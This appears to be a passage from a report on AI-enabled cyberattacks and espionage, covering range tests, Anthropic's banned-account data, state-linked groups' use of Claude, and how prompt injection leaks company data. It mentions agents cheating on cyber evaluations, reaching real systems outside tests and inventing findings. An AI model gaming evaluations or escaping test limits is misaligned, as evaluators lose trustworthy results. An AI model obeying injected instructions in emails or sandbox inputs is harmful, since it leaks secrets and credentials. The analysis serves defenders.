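Tests with more varied tasks show a smaller jump. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the evaluation company Irregular, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so human ratings of difficulty don't match what the models find difficult very well. GPT-6 Astra is clearly the stronger model in both evaluations, but a range scored only as solved or unsolved can make a large improvement look like a jump from total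 failure to total success.

AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model meets this threshold if, without human help, it can either develop working attacks on unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or devise and carry out a new strategy against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. The Zero Energy result is evidence for the second ability, though it comes from a single simulated target.

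### Budgets, costs and trends

A model's score depends partly on how much computing its testers pay for. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, and a well-funded intelligence service could spend more. Low prices matter more to criminals. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that a range test of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 but $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). AISI found that this model and another recent open-weight model performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

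AISI also tracks a "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months, which means nearly threefold growth a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Both estimates are for success on 80% of tasks, and the February estimate assumes a limit of 2.5 million tokens, far below what the Zero Energy runs used. Later models exceeded even the faster trend.

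Evaluators have to check what an agent did as well as its score, because an agent that finds a shortcut to the answer hasn't shown the skill the test was meant to measure. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from four companies have also reached real systems outside the test environment while being tested.

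### The 832 banned accounts

The largest published record of offenders comes from Anthropic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators found the accounts, which were selected from a larger number of bans because they had enough detail to classify what the users did.

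They wrote a summary of each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, which produced 13,873 observations. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact.

The score adds these components, whereas traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact. Multiplication gives zero if any component is zero, so a user who built working malware but had no known victim would score zero. With addition, that user still gets a score above zero. The drawback is that the score measures how much an account should concern defenders, not whether an attack would succeed.

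Most users wanted help preparing attacks. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) used Claude to develop malware, and 574 (69%) used it for the wider category of building attack capabilities. Many also asked for help hiding their tools. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a victim's network).

These 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. No other technique was as strong a marker of high risk. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), as did the number of techniques (0.27), so each accounts for less than a tenth of the variation. Four in five users worked through Claude Code, so using an agent did not distinguish high-risk users either.

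Guru and colleagues conclude that the most dangerous users differ from the rest in orchestration, which is how a user connects a model to tools and chains the stages of an attack. Their main example, GTG-1002, received the maximum score of 100 but used 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more.

The conclusion is plausible, but the data support it only indirectly. MITRE ATT&CK has no category for orchestration, so the authors could not count it across the accounts. They inferred its importance from examining GTG-1002 in detail and from the fact that skill and breadth did not explain the scores. The link between lateral movement and high risk may also be partly circular, because they describe lateral movement as one of the activities with the highest risk weight in their scoring. They did check for circularity in technical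 skill, and removing it from the score left the ranking almost unchanged.

The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the people who misuse a model run live intrusions and the rest only write tools. If the developer catches 25% of the intruders and 10% of the toolmakers, intruders make up 22% of its bans. If it later catches 50% of the intruders and still 10% of the toolmakers, the intruders' share rises to 36%, even though nobody has changed their behaviour.

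### How reliable developers' reports are

A developer sees only what happens on its own platform. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributes the growth in these attacks largely to ready-made hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. Resellers may hide many customers behind one account. Anthropic's 832 accounts therefore represent people who chose Claude and were caught, and more careful attackers may have gone elsewhere.

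Some claims in a developer's report deserve more trust than others:

| Claim | Developer's evidence | Possible outside check |
|---|---|---|
| What a user asked the model to do | Its own logs | Logs on an attacker's server, if someone finds it |
| Whether a break-in succeeded | The model's output, which can include false successes | The victim's records |
| Who the user was | Language, working hours, targets, account details | Other investigators who follow the same group |
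| Whether misuse is growing | Bans over time | Counts of incidents from governments and security firms |

Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches included some of the results from the banned accounts, but they came from the same Anthropic data, so the report doesn't independently confirm them.

Developers also decide which cases to publish, and a striking case attracts more attention than failed attempts. They have commercial reasons to present their models as powerful and their investigators as vigilant, and reports about foreign hackers can help them in political debates over AI. Guru and colleagues predict that AI will help defenders more than attackers in the long run, a forecast that suits the commercial interests of a company that sells AI. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued in September 2026 that attackers can currently use AI more freely than defenders can.

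Other organisations that measure hacking skill have interests too. The US defence contractor Booz Allen publishes an index of models' offensive ability, and Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) uses the results to call for American "cyber overmatch". These interests don't make the measurements wrong. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, makes fun of the index's name but appreciates that the test is fairly straightforward. Anthropic's reports include embarrassing details, such as how attackers deceived Claude and how Claude invented findings. These admissions are more credible than claims that flatter the company.

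Government observations provide a partial check on the trend. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in early November 2026 experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Both can be true if attackers are using AI for intrusions they would have carried out anyway. The NCSC gave no figures in its warning and said the attackers were not exploiting new weaknesses.

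Agents can do original security research in a cyber range, but Sanabria suspects that most criminals don't need it because they still make money from flaws that are years old. This is another possible reason why tests look more alarming than records of misuse. The dates also matter, since Anthropic's data end in March 2026, a month before any model finished The Last Ones.

### What it would take to measure uplift

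The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised trial. Researchers would recruit beginners and experts, randomly assign half of each group to work with an agent, and give everyone the same range and time limit. Participants without an agent should still have ordinary hacking software and web search, as real attackers do. Researchers would then calculate uplift separately for beginners and experts, as the difference in success rates between those with an agent and those without.

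Such trials need many people. Suppose 20% of beginners can complete a range without AI and 40% can with it. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 80 people in each group. If each person worked for 20 hours, AISI's estimate for The Last Ones, the trial would take about 3,200 hours of work.

Neither AISI's range tests nor Anthropic's account data contain this comparison. Zorz notes that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker on Zero Energy. The risk score for banned accounts includes the model's contribution, but Anthropic judged that contribution from the users' activity, without a control group. The closest attempt appears to be an AISI framework for measuring how text-based models can assist offenders in three fraud and cybercrime scenarios, but it does not cover intrusions by agents like those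 in the ranges.

Range results still provide some evidence about uplift. If an agent can take over a network by itself, so can a beginner who can run it with its safeguards off. The agent's success rate is therefore roughly the minimum the beginner can achieve under the same conditions. An expert who could have broken in anyway may mostly save time.

The share of work an agent does is a poorer guide. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work in the GTG-1002 campaign. Automating that much would let the same people run five to ten times as many operations, but only if they would otherwise have done all of that work themselves and if they spent no time checking for the agent's mistakes.

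Even a good trial would miss part of the effect, because its participants attack when researchers ask them to. Cheap agents may also lead more people to attempt attacks, or existing groups to attack victims they used to ignore. To measure this, researchers would have to follow real attacks before and after a tool becomes available, and compare victims the tool can easily reach with similar ones it can't. They would also have to account for changes in defence, such as the record rate at which software makers issued security updates in summer 2026.

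## How agents find and exploit company secrets

Cheap agents may lead spies to target companies they used to ignore, depending partly on what those companies' secrets are worth to a thief. A stolen design has little value to someone who can't build the product, and most of what a company keeps on its computers isn't secret or interesting. Agents can help at each stage of espionage, from choosing a company to using its know-how, but they help much more at some stages than at others.

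### What counts as economic espionage

Section 1831 of the U.S. Code, *Economic espionage* (2021), makes it a crime to steal, copy or knowingly receive a trade secret while intending or knowing that doing so will benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent. It also covers attempts and conspiracies. A trade secret is information that has economic value because others don't know it, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect.

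A foreign instrumentality can be any business that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Four*, an archived guide for prosecutors.

Section 1832 of the U.S. Code covers ordinary theft of trade secrets, such as one company stealing from another. The thief must intend to benefit someone other than the owner and must know or intend that the theft will injure the owner. Section 1831 has no such requirement about injury, as the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) explains. The heat-pump manufacturer's agent could end up on either side of these lines:

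| Activity | Example | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive intelligence | The agent reads rivals' published prices and job advertisements | Generally lawful |
| Theft of trade secrets | The agent uses a stolen password to copy a rival's compressor design | Section 1832 |
| Economic espionage | The agent copies the same design for a manufacturer that a foreign state owns | Section 1831 |
| Spying on a government | The agent copies a ministry's emails about subsidies | Other laws, unless the emails contain a company's trade secrets |

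The agent may take the same steps in both theft cases. Its logs could show what it copied, but prosecutors would need other evidence of who was meant to benefit.

### GTG-20006, from target list to stolen design

GTG-20006, the Russian-linked group that automated much of its spying, ran an operation that fell into several of these categories. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the group attacked or planned to attack, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Much of the operation was spying on governments. For instance, the group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African technology authority. But it also repeatedly targeted makers of military drones and their suppliers.

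Anthropic considers its evidence consistent with public reports that link the group to Midnight Blizzard, a long-established Russian hacking group. Microsoft (2026) attributes one of the campaigns that Anthropic describes to a sub-cluster of Midnight Blizzard. The US and UK governments have attributed Midnight Blizzard to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Midnight Blizzard Targets Travelers via Captive Portals*.

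#### Choosing a target

People chose the targets, as they did in the GTG-1002 campaign. Anthropic doesn't explain who wanted the drone technology or why the operators picked these manufacturers, but records from the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, show how such choices can come about. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) describes how East German companies sent the Stasi wish lists. In November 1986, the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena applied for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. The Stasi numbered the application and later recorded which stolen items had partly fulfilled it.

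A request like this comes from engineers who know what they lack. An agent can find many chipmakers, but without such a request it has little basis for deciding which of their secrets would solve a particular factory's problem.

#### Collecting public information

GTG-20006 used AI to collect information from public sources and build lists of people to deceive by email. Anthropic describes more elaborate research by GTG-17003, a China-based user who claimed to lead a three-person team producing defence intelligence publications. Only days after a vehicle-mounted weapon against drone swarms became public, the user wanted to identify a microwave-generating component in it and the component's supplier.

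Claude helped compare candidates, assign them probabilities and revise those probabilities as evidence came in. It also mapped the publicly reported ownership of possible suppliers, because the weapon's makers had hidden their supply chain. The team used more than a dozen open and commercial databases and produced briefings with appendices of about 45 pages. The team hoped to reverse-engineer the weapon and develop countermeasures.

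Anthropic reports no theft in this case. The method resembles competitive intelligence, although the intended readers were senior Chinese party, military or security officials. A supplier's name is still useful to anyone planning a theft, and a small supplier may have weaker defences than the weapon's manufacturer.

#### Gaining access

GTG-20006 mainly broke in through phishing that abused the normal sign-in process for cloud email. Agents set up the websites and servers, sent the messages and watched for people who fell for them. The human operator stepped in mostly to refine the agents' instructions.

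The group also targeted travellers by compromising at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. It redirected guests to its own servers, which offered malware disguised as software updates. It then combined hotel guest records with data from guests' devices to pick out people connected with Ukraine, including government officials and drone manufacturers. Microsoft calls this campaign CaptiveCrunch and has followed it since early May 2026. CyberInsider's *Microsoft links hotel Wi-Fi hacks to Russian Midnight Blizzard hackers* adds that AI-assisted operations began as early as February. An engineer's laptop may hold some of the same files as the company's servers, so a spy can use a hotel network to bypass the company's own defences.

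Agents also maintained the group's tools. Some checked whether security products detected the group's malware. If a product did, other agents modified and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer flagged it, then prepared it for use again. Attackers used to need days or weeks of programming after each new detection. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", rebuild tools faster than defenders can learn to recognise them. This applies to defences that look for known malicious files. Defenders can still watch for unusual behaviour, such as someone exporting an entire mailbox, without recognising the tool.

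#### Sorting the material

GTG-20006 exported the mailboxes of at least two drone-component manufacturers in bulk. A mailbox can contain test results, customer complaints and suppliers' quotes among thousands of messages about meetings and holidays. Taking all of it makes sense only if reading it takes little effort. The group used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of data stolen from its various victims.

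The Stasi had to do this work by hand. Its science and technology section had about 260 full-time staff at the end of 1988 and received 15,658 pieces of information that year. When evaluators didn't grade an item on arrival, they typically took about four months to do so. An agent could finish a first reading of such material much faster, but it might overrate some of it, as Claude did in the GTG-1002 campaign.

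#### Turning it into know-how

GTG-20006 stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, including the code, tools and documentation that engineers need to build on it. The group reverse-engineered the system over several days and worked out its architecture, hardware parts and suppliers, as well as details of an unannounced product.

A manufacturer could use these results to copy the architecture, while an army could use them to look for ways to confuse the vision system or interrupt the supply of a critical part. Much of the value to Russia may therefore have been military rather than commercial. Anthropic does not report that anyone built a copy. After reverse-engineering the design, a manufacturer would still have to obtain the parts, set up production and find out why the first units fail.

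### Recruiting human sources

Engineers often know things that nobody has written down, such as which designs the company tried and abandoned. A spy may need a source inside the company to learn these things. Most of the Stasi's informants in the West were salaried employees, mainly engineers or people with science degrees, often in middle-ranking jobs. Skilled officers needed a long time to find a suitable person and win their trust.

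Anthropic's case GTG-14010 shows how a model can take over some of this work, although the operation was political and did not target company secrets. The operators worked in Chinese and sought information about Uyghur units that had recently joined the new Syrian army. The Chinese government regards these units as terrorist groups. Anthropic considers the operation aligned with the Chinese government, but has only low confidence that the person behind it was a contractor for Chinese state security.

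The operation began with messages that separate software had copied from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude turned them into profiles of people who might have access to the units, noting signs of money trouble, separation from family or disillusionment. The operator looked specifically for people with relatives still in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China. Anthropic points out that only someone working with Chinese domestic security could use those relatives as leverage.

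Claude then scored candidates by how approachable they seemed and drafted messages in Syrian Arabic, which the operator did not speak. It translated replies and advised the operator on what to write next. It also played an Arabic-speaking "expert" who checked the messages for mistakes in dialect, military vocabulary and psychology. The operator offered people money for reports on the units. Claude refused several requests, including help with covert interrogation and with creating false personas on a large scale, but the recruitment effort continued. Anthropic does not report whether anyone accepted.

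A commercial spy could follow the same steps to find an engineer with debts or a grievance against an employer. The model's help with language may matter most, because it lets a small team approach people in countries where the team has no staff. It is harder to know whether the model made the approaches more convincing, since nobody compared them with a native speaker's messages.

*Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026) considers how AI will change this kind of work for professional spies. Thomas Mulligan is a RAND Corporation researcher and former CIA case officer, a job that involves recruiting and managing human sources. The CIA's journal published the article, but the views are his own, and he writes mainly about what intelligence services should do rather than what they are doing. He proposes giving a language model a source's social media posts and the service's files on that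 person, so that it could suggest wording, predict objections and advise the officer on what to wear. GTG-14010 had already used a rougher version of this idea.

Mulligan also warns that sources can use AI to deceive the spies who pay them. Someone with a plausible job title could give a model the names of colleagues and details of the organisation, and get a steady supply of invented secrets to sell. Few people used to have the skill to keep up such a deception. An invented design could waste months of engineering work at a company that buys stolen know-how, although engineers can at least test a technical claim. AI may also help to expose false sources. Mulligan cites a system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, but he expects it to do worse in the field.

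He nevertheless predicts that human sources will become more valuable. When every service can afford good technical collection, an advantage must come from information that computers can't reach, such as leaders' intentions or files on machines without a network connection. He also expects AI-assisted surveillance to make secret meetings more dangerous and so more expensive.

Mulligan's argument applies better to a government or a large defence company than to a small component maker. Most of a small firm's secrets are probably stored on computers connected to the internet, where an agent can reach them without anyone's help.

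### When spying pays

A simple cost model shows why smaller firms may now have more to fear. An attempt is worthwhile for the spy if

p × V > c + L

where p is the chance of success, V is the value of the secret to the spy's side, c is the cost of the operation, and L is the expected penalty (the chance of punishment multiplied by its cost). Dividing by p gives the smallest secret worth trying to steal, (c + L) / p. All the numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

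| Operation | p | c | L | Smallest secret worth stealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | 20% | $300,000 | $20,000 | $1.6 million |
| Agents with the same success rate | 20% | $30,000 | $20,000 | $250,000 |
| Agents that defenders notice more often | 10% | $30,000 | $40,000 | $700,000 |

Suppose a small company has a design worth $400,000 to a foreign rival. Stealing it is not worth a human team's effort, but it is well worth doing with cheaper agents that succeed as often as people do. If the agents are easier to detect, and so fail more often and carry a higher risk of punishment, the theft is no longer worthwhile. The result depends on the chance of success and the risk of punishment as well as the agents' cost.

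Anthropic similarly argues that, for attackers in general, autonomy reduces costs while leaving the possible payoffs largely unchanged, so "previously marginal targets" become viable. Anthropic infers this from the speed and number of intrusions it saw. It doesn't publish attackers' budgets or the size of the drone-component makers that GTG-20006 stole from.

Part of c is a fixed cost that a group can spread over many victims. GTG-20006 had a phishing platform, several families of malware and agents that kept them working. Once a group has built these, attacking one more supplier takes little more than computing and a few hours of an operator's attention. This probably favours established groups over newcomers, unless newcomers can download a ready-made framework.

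Cheap agents also make it profitable to look for the few small firms that hold something valuable. If three out of 100 firms have secrets worth $5 million each and the rest have nothing useful, the average value is $150,000. At a 20% success rate, each attack brings in an expected $30,000, which is less than the $50,000 in costs and expected penalties from the second row of the table. If an agent first uses public information to narrow the list to 15 firms that include the three valuable ones, the average value rises to $1 million and the expected gain to $200,000 per attack. As long as this research is cheap, it makes the campaign profitable even if the agent is no better at hacking.

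Penalties matter more as operating costs fall. If L doubles from $20,000 to $40,000, the minimum value of a secret worth stealing rises by only about 6% for the human team, from $1.6 million to $1.7 million. For the agents in the second row, it rises by 40%, from $250,000 to $350,000.

Under Section 1831, a court can send an individual to prison for up to 15 years and impose a fine of up to $5 million. For an organisation, the maximum fine is $10 million or three times the value of the secret to that organisation, whichever is greater. This value includes the research and development costs the organisation avoided, which makes it close to V in the model. If the theft has a 20% chance of success, a 7% chance of paying the maximum fine would cost the organisation more than it could expect to gain. But these penalties only matter if a court can reach the offender. A company that wants to sell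 products in the United States has to take them into account, while a Russian intelligence officer who stays in Russia can treat L as close to zero.

### How useful stolen know-how is

One assumption of the model is that the spy's side can use what it steals. Sceptics doubt this because stealing a design rarely provides all the skills, materials and equipment that its owner relies on. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) cites the Soviet Union, where stolen technology often led to technical dead ends. If a secret would save a well-equipped rival $1 million but a weaker one could achieve only a fifth of that saving, V for the weaker rival is $200,000, which is too little to justify even the cheaper agents in the table.

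The evidence from East Germany is unusually good because the Stasi's database of stolen scientific and technical information survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. It lists 189,725 items from 1968 to 1989. Glitz and Meyersson assigned most of them to 16 industries by keyword. They tested whether industries that received more information caught up faster with their West German counterparts in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. They controlled for patents, for the initial productivity gap and for lasting differences between industries.

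*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) estimates that without industrial espionage, East Germany's total factor productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. For example, if the East's productivity was 35% of the West's, it would have been about 30% without the espionage. In its summary of the effect across industries, ITIF (2022), a US technology policy think tank, reports that an increase of one standard deviation in the flow of stolen information reduced the productivity gap by 7.3 percentage points.

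A correlation like this could mislead if the Stasi sent its spies to industries that were about to catch up anyway. In the 2017 working paper, Glitz and Meyersson also estimated the effect using only the information flow they would expect from informants already in place in 1970, before any later change in priorities. This estimate was slightly larger. They also checked 18 other developed countries, which received none of the stolen information, and found no general link between the espionage and those countries' productivity relative to West Germany's. These checks make the result fairly convincing, though they can't rule out every other explanation.

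The study also supports part of the sceptics' case, because nearly all the benefit came from a few very good items. Stasi evaluators graded about 40% of the material and judged only 2.8% of the graded items "very valuable". Those items had a large effect on productivity, while the far more numerous "average" and "valuable" ones had no measurable effect. Items with low grades also seemed to help somewhat, so the evaluators' judgement was probably imperfect.

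The benefits were also greatest where East German industry was already fairly advanced. In the working paper, the same amount of information helped about six times as much in the quarter of cases closest to West German productivity as in the third quarter. In the quarter furthest behind, the effect was indistinguishable from zero, probably because a factory needs capable engineers and suitable equipment before it can use someone else's design.

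Espionage also displaced East Germany's own research. Industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. OODA Loop, a security news site, quotes Meyersson as calling espionage "a way to keep up" and "not a strategy to become a world leader". The Stasi put more effort into computers and electronics than into any other industry. According to the working paper, the productivity gap in that industry still widened between 1972 and 1989, though it would have widened further without espionage.

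The espionage was probably still a bargain for the East German state. The working paper puts the benefit at about 7.3 billion Deutsche Mark in 1988, when the foreign intelligence service's annual operating budget was in the tens of millions of marks. Glitz and Meyersson treat this comparison with caution because the cost figures are unreliable. The comparison also leaves out what factories spent on using the information.

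Unlike today's likely buyers of stolen secrets, East Germany faced a Western trade embargo, had engineers who spoke the same language as the people they stole from, and had a central state that could pass documents directly to its factories. The embargo may matter less than one would expect, because the working paper found espionage about equally useful in industries with more and less access to imports. Agents can now remove much of the language barrier, but they can't supply the skilled workforce and machinery that made the information useful to East Germany.

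The East German results therefore suggest that agents help thieves most by finding the few valuable items in a large haul, and much less by stealing more. The companies most at risk are probably those with rivals only slightly behind them, since these rivals can use what they receive. Software is a partial exception, because a thief can often run a copy without building a factory. This makes the drone's vision software easier to exploit than its hardware, and is one reason AI developers are themselves attractive targets.

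## How AI systems become espionage targets

Companies that use AI but don't develop it can become easier to spy on. Once a company lets an agent read its email, files and customer records, an outsider who can influence the agent may be able to get that information without breaking into the network. AI developers have more to protect, because spies may also want the access keys to their models, large collections of the models' answers, or the models themselves.

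### How prompt injection works

Suppose the heat-pump manufacturer gives its sales staff an agent that reads incoming email, searches the company's files and sends replies. A rival sends an email that looks like a customer enquiry but contains a hidden instruction to include next year's price list in the reply. If the agent follows the instruction, the rival gets the price list without stealing a password or installing malware.

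Prompt injection works because a language model receives the user's request, the scaffold's instructions and the contents of an email as one stream of text, and has to infer which parts to follow. Developers can label the email as untrusted and train the model to ignore commands in it. But training only makes the model less likely to follow them, whereas ordinary software can enforce a rule every time.

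Prompt injection can make an agent leak secrets if the agent reads text that outsiders can influence, has access to private data and can send information out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An agent that reads the web but has no access to private data has no secrets to leak, though an injection may still make it give bad advice. Many office agents need all three abilities to be useful.

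An AI agent can leak information even if it has no tool for sending messages. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. An attacker could exploit it by sending an employee an email with hidden instructions, and the employee didn't have to click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email together with confidential material. Following the instructions, it would then put some of that material into a web address, which the employee's software would load automatically, sending the material to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

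### How often injection succeeds

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 leading models. The 41 scenarios covered tool use, coding and operating a computer. Of 272,000 attempts, 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked in 21 of the scenarios and against models from several families, so an attacker may not need to know which model a company uses.

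A low success rate is less reassuring when attempts cost almost nothing. If each malicious email independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of n emails succeeds is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, or 63% for 200 emails.

An agent that resists an attack in one situation will often resist similar attacks there, so repeated attempts succeed less often than they would if each were independent. VentureBeat reports results from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 that fit this pattern. When the model worked through a graphical interface without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, whereas independent attempts at the same rate would almost certainly have succeeded. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. In a constrained coding environment, none of the 200 attempts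 succeeded even without safeguards, so a company's choice of what the agent can see and do may matter as much as its choice of model.

Later models are harder to attack in at least some settings. Digital Applied (2026) cites the documentation for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. In coding tasks, attackers who adapted their methods succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% against Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 also had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. But Anthropic describes Mythos 5's overall vulnerability to attacks on agents as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8's, so the fivefold improvement in coding probably doesn't apply everywhere.

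### Defences against injection

Some defences are designed to stop the model from obeying injected instructions. Developers train models on examples of injection and use separate classifiers to scan incoming material for suspicious instructions. The tests of Opus 4.6 suggest that these measures help but can fail against a persistent attacker.

Other defences limit the damage if the model obeys. A company can restrict the agent to the files it needs for a task, let it write only to approved addresses, or require approval before anything leaves the company. If the manufacturer's agent can only draft replies, a salesperson could notice the price list before sending the reply. However, users of Anthropic's coding agent approved nearly every request they saw, so approval probably works better when the agent asks for it rarely.

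CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, separates planning from reading untrusted material. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and extracts the data the plan needs, such as a date. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks steps that would send private data to someone who shouldn't have it. A malicious email can still make the second model return a false date, but it can't add a step to the plan.

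In the researchers' tests, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. It suits routine work better than open-ended research, where the agent often has to change its plan based on what it reads.

It is often unclear who should provide these defences. The developer trains the model, a software vendor chooses its tools, and the employer decides which files it can open. The employer may assume that the model resists prompt injection, while the developer assumes that the employer has limited the model's access. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that rules requiring providers to disclose information don't adequately solve this problem of divided responsibility.

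### The AI tool in the Binance theft

Defences against injection may not help if the attacker already controls an employee's computer, because the company's AI tools may accept requests from it as legitimate. In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance after using one of its internal AI tools. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, but North Korea denies this.

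Attackers spent five months gaining access to Binance, as Constantin reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026). In June, an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's colleagues and their work. In September, they approached a second engineer with a fake job offer. After several interviews, this engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware.

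On 20 October, the attackers used the second engineer's computer and the internal AI tool to take over two more machines. One belonged to the engineer they had first targeted in June. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) adds that this machine held a credential for deploying software. Nine days later, the attackers used it to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers.

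Neither account explains what the AI tool did, or whether the attackers deceived a model or simply used the engineer's access. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests the old controls were too loose.

The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* quotes Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, who considers the victim's AI the only new element of the attack. The fake recruiter, malicious files and stolen credentials were familiar methods, and "none of it required a model". Segal advises running unfamiliar code in a disposable virtual machine, away from any work computer. He also recommends that companies promise not to punish employees who report an infection from a job interview, since reporting it reveals they were looking for another job.

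The Binance attackers wanted money, but spies could use the same kind of access to look for designs or source code. They also wouldn't need to learn where everything is if they had an AI tool that can search the whole company.

### GTG-50020 and the AI suppliers

A Russian-speaking criminal actor that Anthropic calls GTG-50020 used prompt injection against companies in the AI industry. It had previously attacked hotel booking and financial technology platforms. In one of those intrusions, it took about 26 gigabytes of data and wanted $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it.

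The actor then targeted an AI vendor's automated evaluation sandbox, an isolated environment for running tests. According to Anthropic, malicious instructions caused the sandbox to expose the credentials it held, including the vendor's API keys for models from several developers. An API key is a code that a customer's software sends with each request so that the developer knows whom to bill. GTG-50020 automatically switched to the stolen keys and continued attacking the vendor and unrelated targets, so the vendor was probably billed for part of the attack on its own systems.

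In a later campaign, the actor adapted one method that had worked for use against about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Anthropic doesn't report how many of these attacks succeeded. The actor's stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model. It tried more than a dozen routes, and all of them failed. Anthropic says the actor took the keys from customers and never got into Anthropic's own systems.

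The vendor's mistake was to keep working keys in an environment that processed material from outsiders. Temporary keys with a low spending limit would have made the theft much less valuable. AI developers' dependence on outside firms is harder to deal with. Anthropic reports that other groups have targeted vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes to reach restricted models, so a developer with a well-protected network can still be exposed through a partner.

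### What stolen AI credentials are worth

A thief can sell stolen AI credentials or use them to run agents at the account owner's expense while appearing to be the owner. Brokers supply keys to fraudulent resellers, which use each key until it stops working and then switch to the next. Many of the keys come from companies that accidentally left them in public code, mobile apps or chatbots. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for keys and passwords.

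Stolen keys can support an operation for weeks. ShinyHunters affiliates used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and the French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist's software switched between keys so that its requests blended in with those of the keys' owners.

In the cost model for espionage, free computing reduces c, the cost of the operation, and a false identity reduces L, the expected penalty. The false identity is probably worth more to a spy, because the Zero Energy runs suggest that computing for a single intrusion is already cheap. Stolen credentials also let in people who can't open their own account, such as users in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models.

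Customers of cheap resellers can become victims too. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, advertised discounted access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers. Some resellers also save and sell customers' conversations. If an engineer pastes a confidential design into such a service, the reseller could sell it to an unknown buyer without anyone breaking into the company.

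### How distillation works

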